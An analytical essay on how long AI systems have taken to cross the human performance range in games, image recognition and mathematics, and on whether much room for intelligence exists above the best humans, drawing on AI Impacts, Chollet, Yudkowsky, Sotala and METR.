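Suppose that AI really does need little development effort to cross the range of human ability. On an invented scale, a chimpanzee might score 20, an average person 99 and Einstein 100. An AI system that gained one point a month would go from average to Einstein in a month. If superintelligence began at 101, the system would reach it a month later, but if it began at 200, that would take more than eight years. A narrow human range doesn't determine where superintelligence begins, which depends partly on the definition.

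Yudkowsky could answer that small changes in design produce enormous differences in achievement, so one more small change might do the same. That would follow if such changes kept producing large gains beyond the level of the best humans. But the range of human ability at a task can also be narrow because people are already close to the limit. Almost all adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so their abilities barely differ, and an AI system that matches the average adult has almost no room to improve.

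Grace's argument raises a similar possibility for brains. If the cleverest people are those with the fewest faults, they may be close to the best that the human design allows. Going further would then require a better design, which AI may have, since it isn't built like a brain.

AI Impacts deliberately leaves open how far possible intelligence extends above the human level. The usual argument that it extends far above is that humans can build computers and spacecraft and animals can't. This suggests that possible intelligence covers a very wide range, and it would be surprising if humans happened to be at the top. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, questions that argument and describes a scenario in which AI does not become much more intelligent than humans, which its author considers arguably realistic.

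## How long AI systems take to cross the human range

On several tasks, AI has already gone from beginner level to the level of the best people, taking between three and about fifty years. These times measure development effort in years, which is closer to what we need for a forecast than brain volumes or chess ratings.

### Six dated crossings

AI Impacts measured how long AI took to cross the human range on six tasks, in short case studies published mostly in 2020. It usually counted from when a program matched a beginner to when a program equaled or passed the best human performance on record.

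| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program with a beginner's rating, about 800 | 2006: a program's rating passes the highest human rating | About 49 |
| Go | By 1987: programs play better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
| English draughts | Between 1956 and 1961: a program beats novices | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the world champion | 33 to 38 |
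| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 21 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996: a program just below specialists | 2016: a program level with eight specialists | 20 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012: a program beats the median of five untrained people | 2015: a program beats one trained person | 3 |

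These durations are only as reliable as their start and end dates. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to have given no source for it. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore chose 2006 as the end date, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and Kasparov, still the highest-rated human, was rated 2,851. Using 1997 instead would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

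AlphaGo raises the same problem, because it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a match of only three games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) avoids this by using a later version of the program, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. The later version was probably better than Ke Jie. If he had been as good, he would have been expected to beat the earlier version about nine times in ten, which is unlikely given that he had just lost to it.

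The draughts program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the two drew six games before Tinsley withdrew with cancer, so Chinook was close to the best human level and perhaps not above it.

The StarCraft figure is weaker still. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) takes its starting date from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Those conversations were about the original game, but AlphaStar played its sequel. AlphaStar's opponent had finished only about 13th in that year's championship standings, and AlphaStar compares less well with people when it is limited to giving commands at human speed.

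AI programs for detecting diabetic eye disease seem to have taken two decades to cover what looks like a small part of the human range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares them with eye specialists, who on average caught 82 per cent of the diseased eyes and correctly cleared 95 per cent of the healthy ones. A 1996 program, already near the top of the human range, caught 88 per cent and cleared 84 per cent. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5 per cent and cleared 93.4 per cent. Johnson describes this as about ten years' progress, but the dates are twenty years apart. Several studies in between used different collections of images, so their results are hard to compare.

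AI Impacts also gives two rougher cases. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, AI went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in two or three years, but AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least ten. Robots still seemed to be at the slow and clumsy end of the human range in handling objects. One specialist estimated that they had covered less than one per cent of the distance to human level in 20 years.

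### Why photographs took three years

The ImageNet test gives a program five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner's level at a 19 per cent error rate, the median for five people who tried the test, some of them friends of the staff. It sets the top of the range at 5.1 per cent, the error rate of one person who had studied many of the categories. Hardly anybody labels photographs competitively, so a talented person with years of practice might do much better.

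Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology-policy blog at Princeton University, describes the usual pattern on such tasks. People's error rate stays the same while AI's falls roughly exponentially, so AI eventually passes people and keeps improving. Under this pattern, if the weaker people make k times as many errors as the best, and AI's error rate shrinks by a factor of r each year, AI crosses the human range in log k / log r years.

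On ImageNet, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 4.5 per cent in 2015, or by a factor of about 1.44 a year. The untrained people made 3.7 times as many errors as the trained person. At the program's rate of improvement, crossing that gap would take 3.6 years, close to the three years that AI actually took.

A short crossing can therefore mean that people differ little from one another or that AI is improving quickly. Yudkowsky's diagram, which puts the village idiot beside Einstein, is right only if people differ little. The results on photographs don't settle which explanation is correct, partly because of which pictures were used. MIT researchers showed people images for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, in more than 200,000 trials, to see how long they needed to recognise each one. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reports that the standard test sets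 contain too many pictures that people recognise almost at once. With harder pictures, people might differ more and AI might have needed longer.

### Mathematics since 2024

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems, worth 42 points, for people under 20. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, after people had translated the problems into formal code. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each claimed a gold-medal score with five problems solved. *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (Ammon News) reports that both used general-purpose models that worked in ordinary language. Dawn reported that the olympiad's president confirmed Google's 35 points and that the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. Five human contestants scored the full 42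 points that year.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had scored 100 per cent at a top maths contest, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, GMA Network reported. So AI went from a silver medal to full marks in two years. But the contestants are among the best young mathematicians in the world, so the two years cover only the top of the human range.

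The exam also changes every year, so a model's score can rise because the problems were easier. On the difficulty scale that Epoch AI uses for olympiad problems, the 2025 exam had three problems rated 7, two rated 8 and one rated 9. Google's gold-medal system solved all except the one rated 9. Epoch AI gave the public version of the same model two problems from 2024, rated 8 and 9, and it solved neither.

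Progress seems to have been faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, which can take specialists weeks. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model in July 2025, o4-mini, had solved 6.3 per cent. That is three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. GPT-5 Pro then solved 13 per cent, or six problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 97.6 per cent. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the latter score to 98 per cent and describes the test as saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones.

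The early and late scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI had found faults in two Tier 4 problems by January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June it corrected twelve of the original 50 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In the extreme case, if no answer to any of those 19 problems could have earned a point, a perfect solver would have scored 62 per cent on the old set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 per cent would be equivalent to about 61 per cent on the 31 sound problems. The real effect was probably smaller, because a model can still earn the point on some faulty problems, but part of the jump from 38 to 83 per cent may have come from repairing the test.

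Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems. This access doesn't seem to have helped its models much. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Even after these corrections, the improvement was very large, and it seems to have come mainly from better models rather than more attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. A year later, models were solving nearly all of the problems.

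Tier 4 does not mark where the human range begins or ends, though. A mathematician would probably struggle with problems from distant fields, so Astra's score may well exceed what any individual could manage in a few weeks. But specialists wrote and checked the problems, so a score of 100 per cent would only match what they know as a group.

### What changed

AI systems took a long time to cross the human range in some areas because people still had to find good methods and build fast enough computers. Once both existed for chess, the crossing was quick. In 2017 AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play within 24 hours of training.

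The computing power available to AI also grows faster now, if we count spending and better algorithms. Over the 49 years that chess took, hardware alone improved 1.5-fold a year, so the same money bought about 430 million times as much computation by the end. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute, the same increase takes less than nine years. So AI could now cross the human range several times faster, even if the distance were the same.

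Developers also no longer start from scratch for each task. Chinook could only play draughts, and the work of programming it didn't help anyone build a system that recognises photographs. A general model has already learned about many subjects from text, so it may start a new task well above a beginner's level. Mathematics has the further advantage that answers can be checked automatically.

Recent measurements of AI in mathematics start above the level of an average adult. To compare mathematics with chess, we would have to start when AI matched an average adult, perhaps around 2023, when GPT-4 did well on school exams. If AI has now matched the best mathematicians, it crossed the human range in three or four years. That would be quick compared with chess, but whether AI has matched them is still disputed.

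AI may have got further in mathematics than elsewhere. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026, at 166, and set a record of 170 on the mathematical version of the index. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Its mathematics score is only modestly higher than its other two, so mathematics is not far ahead of other abilities that benchmarks can test. But the index doesn't mark the level of the best human, so it can't show when AI systems cross the human range.

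### Open problems

In August 2026 Epoch AI made a test from 68 unsolved math problems (Adamczewski and Bloom 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of the questions Paul Erdős posed, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on its own, with at most $300 and 72 hours.

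In this run GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra a larger budget and more attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved five problems in total for over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. It solved one problem in all six attempts, for as little as $47, while 172 attempts at other problems all failed. So Astra solved a few of these problems cheaply and repeatedly, but made no recorded progress on most of the rest.

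Solving two of the 68 problems does not put Astra below the best mathematicians, because everyone who had tried these problems had failed, and no one would expect a mathematician to solve two of them in three days each. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but people needed 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise it, mainly because they had to prove a deep known theorem from scratch.

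The result also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of the set in about two months. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's mass release earlier that month. AI companies generally disclose little about how many attempts such results take, so the 17 solutions show that AI can now solve a fair number of such problems, but not how often it fails.

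### Research without a checker

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that no program can check. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. They gave the agents each paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work.

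The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. Authors may judge work harshly when its approach differs from their own, and two papers are a tiny sample. Still, the theorems don't show that AI can direct open-ended research on its own.

In November, METR found that AI models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, though they continued to improve exponentially on some tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff did not consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

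Help Net Security reported in September that, by OpenAI's own figures, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents completed successfully. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied.

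The evidence from Anthropic points towards faster progress. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If "most" means at least half, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.45 to 1.9 on the central estimate. So it is not yet clear that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, or that a doubling would last.

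Earlier estimates were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more only six weeks before. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without people. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

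In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but if the figure is even roughly right, that gain in individual work less than doubled the rate of progress. Something else must be limiting most of the work, such as computation for experiments or the time it takes to decide what to try.

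### From the best human to superintelligence

The time AI takes to cross the human range can help predict how long it will take to get from the best human's level to superintelligence, but only by showing how fast AI is improving, because the width of the human range doesn't determine where superintelligence begins. The speed of improvement may also change.

If AI had kept improving at labelling photographs at its 2010 to 2015 rate, it would have needed another six years after matching a trained person to make a tenth as many errors. Progress after 2015 was slower, according to AI Impacts. One reason to expect a similar slowdown elsewhere is that AI learns a great deal from human work, which stops being a guide once AI is better than the people who produced it. Training against an automatic checker may avoid this problem in mathematics, as playing against itself did for AlphaZero in chess.

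Progress could also speed up. AI Impacts warns that past crossing times are a poor guide if AI starts improving itself, because people did all the work in those cases. If the acceleration at Anthropic continues, AI is already beginning to improve itself.

People often extrapolate METR's time horizons instead. A model's 50 per cent horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. It has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, or a little over two years. Reaching 200,000 expert-years, the earlier example for the strict definition of superintelligence, would take about 25 doublings, or just over eight years.

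These calculations rely on a trend that METR has trouble measuring. In May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it starts to fail half the time, so METR needs plenty of tasks near that length to measure it. Suppose that only five tasks take people more than 16 hours. A model that solves two of them and a model that solves four would get very different horizons, although the difference might be luck. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. But METR has estimated how long people would take to do them, and estimates are presumably less reliable than timings.

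Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models and 228 of the tasks used to measure the horizon, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the horizon may have come from this easy stretch. Even a year-long horizon would not amount to superintelligence, since it means doing what a competent person could do in a year.

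Superintelligence, on Bostrom's definition, has to exceed people in virtually all domains, so the slowest domains determine when it arrives. Suppose AI passes the best humans in nine fields within three years and takes twenty in the tenth. The average crossing takes less than five years, but if the tenth field is essential, superintelligence takes twenty. AI has crossed the human range in games, image recognition and perhaps parts of mathematics, where someone can check each answer. Nobody can yet measure how long the crossing takes for choosing good research questions, because AI hasn't reached the top of the human range there.

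Crossing times count against the view that AI must spend decades in the human range of every new field. AI took decades in chess and Go because computers were slower and people had not yet found better methods. In fields where results can be checked reliably, it would not be surprising if AI took only a few years to get from the level of an ordinary practitioner to that of the best. But we can't infer from this how long AI will take to get far beyond the best, even in those fields.

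## How much room there is above the best humans

Some researchers expect AI's lead over people to stay modest because they think nothing can be far better than the best humans, at least at the core of what we call intelligence.

### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the well-known ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency at learning. On this definition, from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a system is more intelligent if it needs less experience to learn something new. Chollet wanted to allow fair comparisons between AI systems and people. Skill alone is not a fair measure, because a developer can increase a system's skill by giving it enough training data.

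Learning efficiency has a maximum, because even a perfect learner needs some information. Suppose a perfect learner needs 10 examples to master a puzzle, a bright person needs 12, and a program needs 10,000. The program could become 1,000 times as efficient, but the person could become only 1.2 times as efficient.

Chollet thinks people are already close to optimal intelligence. In posts from March 2026, quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he objected to talk of future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He wrote that raising intelligence is less like "making the tower taller" than like "making the ball rounder". Once a ball is nearly round, more polishing hardly changes it. He accepts that clever individuals haven't quite reached the optimum, and that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most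 of these advantages from external tools, such as notebooks and computers.

If Chollet is right, present AI may be close in ability to the best possible mind, but only because little further improvement is possible. The quality superintelligence Bostrom imagined, as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, would be impossible. Machines could still be much faster and more numerous than people.

It is easier to show that an optimum exists than that people are near it. Scores on ARC, a test in which people see very few examples, do not show how close anyone is to the optimum, because they compare people with machines and not with a perfect learner. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet, gives the usual evidence that people are near it, which is that they score about 85 per cent on ARC and AI systems score much lower. That comparison is out of date. The ARC Prize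 Foundation, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version. People still do better on a newer version, ARC-AGI-3, where they can solve every environment and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up in September.

### An optimum for which problems?

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to an earlier essay by Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own institute, MIRI. One of his examples shows how a learner can be close to optimal on one kind of problem and far from it on another.

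Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Laplace's rule, a simple formula that needs no prior knowledge of the coin, estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, the estimate is 151/227, or about 67 per cent. The rule's estimate gets close to 73 per cent within a couple of hundred tosses, so even a perfect learner can't beat it by much.

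Suppose the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule converges on a one-in-three chance of heads and never improves on that, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts every toss. The rule is nearly perfect for ordinary coins but cannot detect sequences. People may likewise be nearly perfect at the patterns they can recognise but miss others entirely.

Yudkowsky places an ideal method called Solomonoff induction above people on this scale. It considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No real machine could carry it out, so the best achievable learner must fall short of it. The example shows that there is room above people in principle, but not how much of that room is useful.

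In his 2017 essay, Chollet also argued that if intelligence gave people great power, those with exceptional IQs would already have taken over the world or solved its major problems. Yudkowsky replied that the most brilliant people in history didn't have brains 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than everyone else's, and couldn't have had complicated new mental machinery either. If an ability needed ten genetic parts and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. So we can infer little from the limits of human achievement about minds that are larger, faster or built differently.

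Yudkowsky's best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started without any human games and, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything people knew about Go. No human could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters. He asked anyone who thinks human limits also apply to AI to explain why Go is an exception.

One possible explanation is that a program can play millions of games against itself and always learn who won, which isn't possible in fields that depend on slow experiments.

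Kevin Kelly, whose essay questions whether "smarter than humans" means anything, also raised the possibility of a limit close to us, asking, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written in reply, argues that many of our limits are biological:

- Larger brains would use more energy, and babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal.
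- Nerve cells in the cortex are already nearly small enough to start firing at random.
- Signals travel slowly between distant parts of the brain.

An AI system wouldn't have these constraints, but it would have others, such as the cost of chips and electricity. This argument works better against Kelly than against Chollet, because Chollet's optimum applies to any learner, whatever it is made of.

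Even if an upper limit exists, it could be very high. Yudkowsky calls the opposite assumption "bounded, therefore harmless", and compares it to thinking a fireproof suit would protect you from a supernova because a supernova isn't infinitely hot.

### Speed, memory and copying

Chollet's claim that people can get speed and memory from external tools is the easiest part of his position to dispute. Towell points out that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only around seven at a time. If a pattern depends on how hundreds of variables interact, no group of seven will reveal it.

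People also absorb information slowly. In 2018 the record for memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards was 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits of information per second. At that rate, memorising one gigabyte would take 14 years without sleep.

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of building blocks. Scientists had worked on the problem for decades with notebooks, supercomputers and every other tool they had. AlphaFold probably isn't efficient in Chollet's sense, because it learned from a huge collection of shapes that scientists had already worked out by experiment. But this supports Towell's argument, since a system with a lot of memory and only moderate efficiency did what those scientists could not.

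Noah Smith thinks there may be many such patterns, which he calls "cloud laws". They are regular enough for a machine to exploit but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Human language seems to be one of them, because linguists spent decades looking for simple rules to explain it, and language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding those rules.

Smith suspects that human judgement may be close to the best possible, but he also points to two advantages of AI that don't require greater intelligence. An owner can copy an AI system as often as computing power allows, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. AI could also gather practical knowledge now scattered among many workers. The German company Zeiss, for example, makes extremely smooth mirrors for chip-making machines using many small tricks that different employees know and nobody could write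 down. Sensors throughout a factory might let AI learn such tricks much faster.

Computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet in 2017 that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people change history, but he thought that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate science. Yudkowsky guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might make progress about 50 times as fast, even without new physics or biology experiments. That may be too optimistic, because progress at Anthropic has less than doubled even though its staff think AI makes them about 12 times as productive. But Yudkowsky imagined speeding up all of the researchers' thinking, including their decisions about what to try, which Anthropic hasn't done.

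Chollet could say that civilisation as a whole already has the speed and memory that individuals lack. Yudkowsky answered that groups of people combine their abilities badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four chess masters. Copies of one AI system might combine their abilities much better, because they can share what they know directly.

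More thinking helps less when most of a project's cost is for something else. According to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while the factories that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. Even if the thinking at Los Alamos had been free, the project would have cost almost as much. But better thinkers might have found a cheaper way to produce the uranium, so intelligence might have saved more than 4 per cent.

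### How far AI could see ahead

Sotala treats intelligence mostly as the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal. This makes it easier to study how much room there is above the best humans, because a good deal is known about how experts make predictions and where they fail.

Experts learn to recognise the few details that matter. Sotala retells the story of a firefighter who sprayed water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire and noticed that the water had little effect. The room was also too hot and too quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement below.

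People acquire this kind of skill only where the world is regular and they quickly find out whether they were right. James Shanteau's review of professions found that weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Intelligence analysts are in the second group because they rarely face the same problem twice and may never learn whether their judgement was correct. More intelligence might not help much in such jobs unless the feedback also improves.

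AI could still do better than people at simulation, or working out how several causes will combine. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Sotala suggests that an AI system could follow many lines of inquiry at once, combine them in one explicit model, and correct the model when a prediction failed. But more memory alone wouldn't be enough, because human working memory seems to depend partly on knowing what to ignore.

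A few extra considerations can make a surprising difference. Klein describes a professor who predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy by considering only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. People with less expertise named only the first two and couldn't simulate what would happen at all.

The best evidence that ordinary forecasters are not near the limit comes from Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest. Superforecasters, the contest's best participants, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Tetlock scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and random guessing scores 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached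 0.07.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who always gave the right answer the same probability would need to give it 57 per cent to score 0.37, 65 per cent to score 0.25 and 81 per cent to score 0.07. (The second-year questions may have been easier.)

Chance limits how good this score can be. If each event has a 90 per cent chance of going one way, a perfect forecaster will average 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. For that average to be 0.07, the chance would have to be 96 per cent. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.07 was due to chance, so an AI system could improve on it by a lot or not at all.

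The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that chance accounts for most of the error left in the best human forecasts. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. A forecasting tournament could prove this prediction wrong, which makes it one of the clearest tests of the view that people are near the limit.

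No one can forecast reliably beyond some distance into the future. Tetlock found that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away. The weather is also hard to predict far ahead, because small errors in the measurements keep growing. If these errors doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a reliable forecast by less than a week, and measurements a million times as accurate would extend it by about 40 days.

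Sotala concluded that these limits are real but that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence. He also suggested that mathematics could benefit early. Theorem provers at the time could check whether a step was valid but not whether it was worth taking, and he thought systems trained to recognise promising steps might supply the missing intuition. AI systems that search for proofs and check them in Lean work roughly this way.

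### Margins over the best people

Games show how far AI can get ahead of the best people. In chess, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a win as one point and a draw as half. When the program Rybka passed Kasparov's rating in 2006, it was 51 points ahead, giving it an expected score of 57 per cent.

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached, while the strongest chess programs are rated above 3,600 on separate lists. A 700-point lead gives the program an expected score of just over 98 per cent, so in 100 games Carlsen could expect three or four draws and no wins. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another, and the two scales may not match.

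A chess program's Elo lead over a grandmaster can't grow forever. Suppose a grandmaster can draw one game in 50 against even a perfect player. The grandmaster's expected score is then at least 1 per cent, so no program can get more than about 800 points ahead. Chess programs may keep finding better moves for years without doing much better against humans.

In Go, a later version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, which makes it about 360 points stronger by the same formula. Another measure is the handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker player starts with on the board. In December 2019 Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, played the Korean program HanDol with a two-stone handicap, winning the first such game and losing the second. If much stronger programs still couldn't regularly beat professionals who had three or four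 extra stones, that would suggest a ceiling.

A large average lead can also hide weaknesses. El Financiero's *¿Será realmente la Inteligencia Artificial General (AGI) la “última invención”?* reports that in 2023 researchers found a way for an amateur to reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions. Programs that were far above human level in normal games played far below it in those positions.

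Persuasion is one of the few skills outside games where this room has been measured. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against the idea that people must be near the limit of a skill that evolution favored. But persuasion has a ceiling, because some people won't give money whatever they are told. If canvassers persuade one person in ten to donate, nobody can persuade more than ten times as many.

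### Whether scientists are near the limit

*Davidmanheim's Shortform* (Davidmanheim, 2025), a collection of short LessWrong posts, contrasts superintelligence that stays within understandable bounds, as in chess, with superintelligence that can grow until it is impossible to understand. Which kind is possible seems to depend on the field.

Some research tasks have a limit on how well anyone can do them. Drawing conclusions from a fixed set of data is one, since nobody can extract more information than the data contain. Proving new theorems has no obvious limit, because mathematicians never run out of questions.

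The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture used mostly known mathematics, which is evidence that people had not found everything that could be proved with it. Chollet could reply that people needed only more time, not a better kind of intelligence. But that distinction may not matter for forecasting what AI will achieve.

Several measurements could show how much room there is in other sciences:

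- **Experiments needed to find a rule.** If 1,024 rules are equally likely and each experiment has a yes-or-no answer, even a perfect scientist needs ten experiments on average. Scientists who needed 12 would be close to the limit, and those who needed 50 would not.
- **Predictions of repeated experiments.** Two laboratories that run the same experiment will get slightly different results. If experts can predict a result about as accurately as an earlier run of the same experiment does, more intelligence can't improve the prediction much.
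- **Late discoveries.** Historians could look for discoveries that needed no new observations, and measure how long the necessary evidence had been available. Long delays would mean that people often miss what is in front of them.
- **Returns to better AI.** Researchers could give successive AI models the same data and see whether their conclusions keep improving.

Nautilus describes a related approach from Hector Zenil's team, which compares AI with an ideal system that predicts everything predictable. The team uses a theory of randomness to work out what can't be predicted.

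If AI models stopped improving on the same data, that would be good evidence of a ceiling only if the models were very different. Models trained in similar ways might all miss the same pattern, just as every copy of Laplace's rule would miss the repeating pattern heads, tails, tails.
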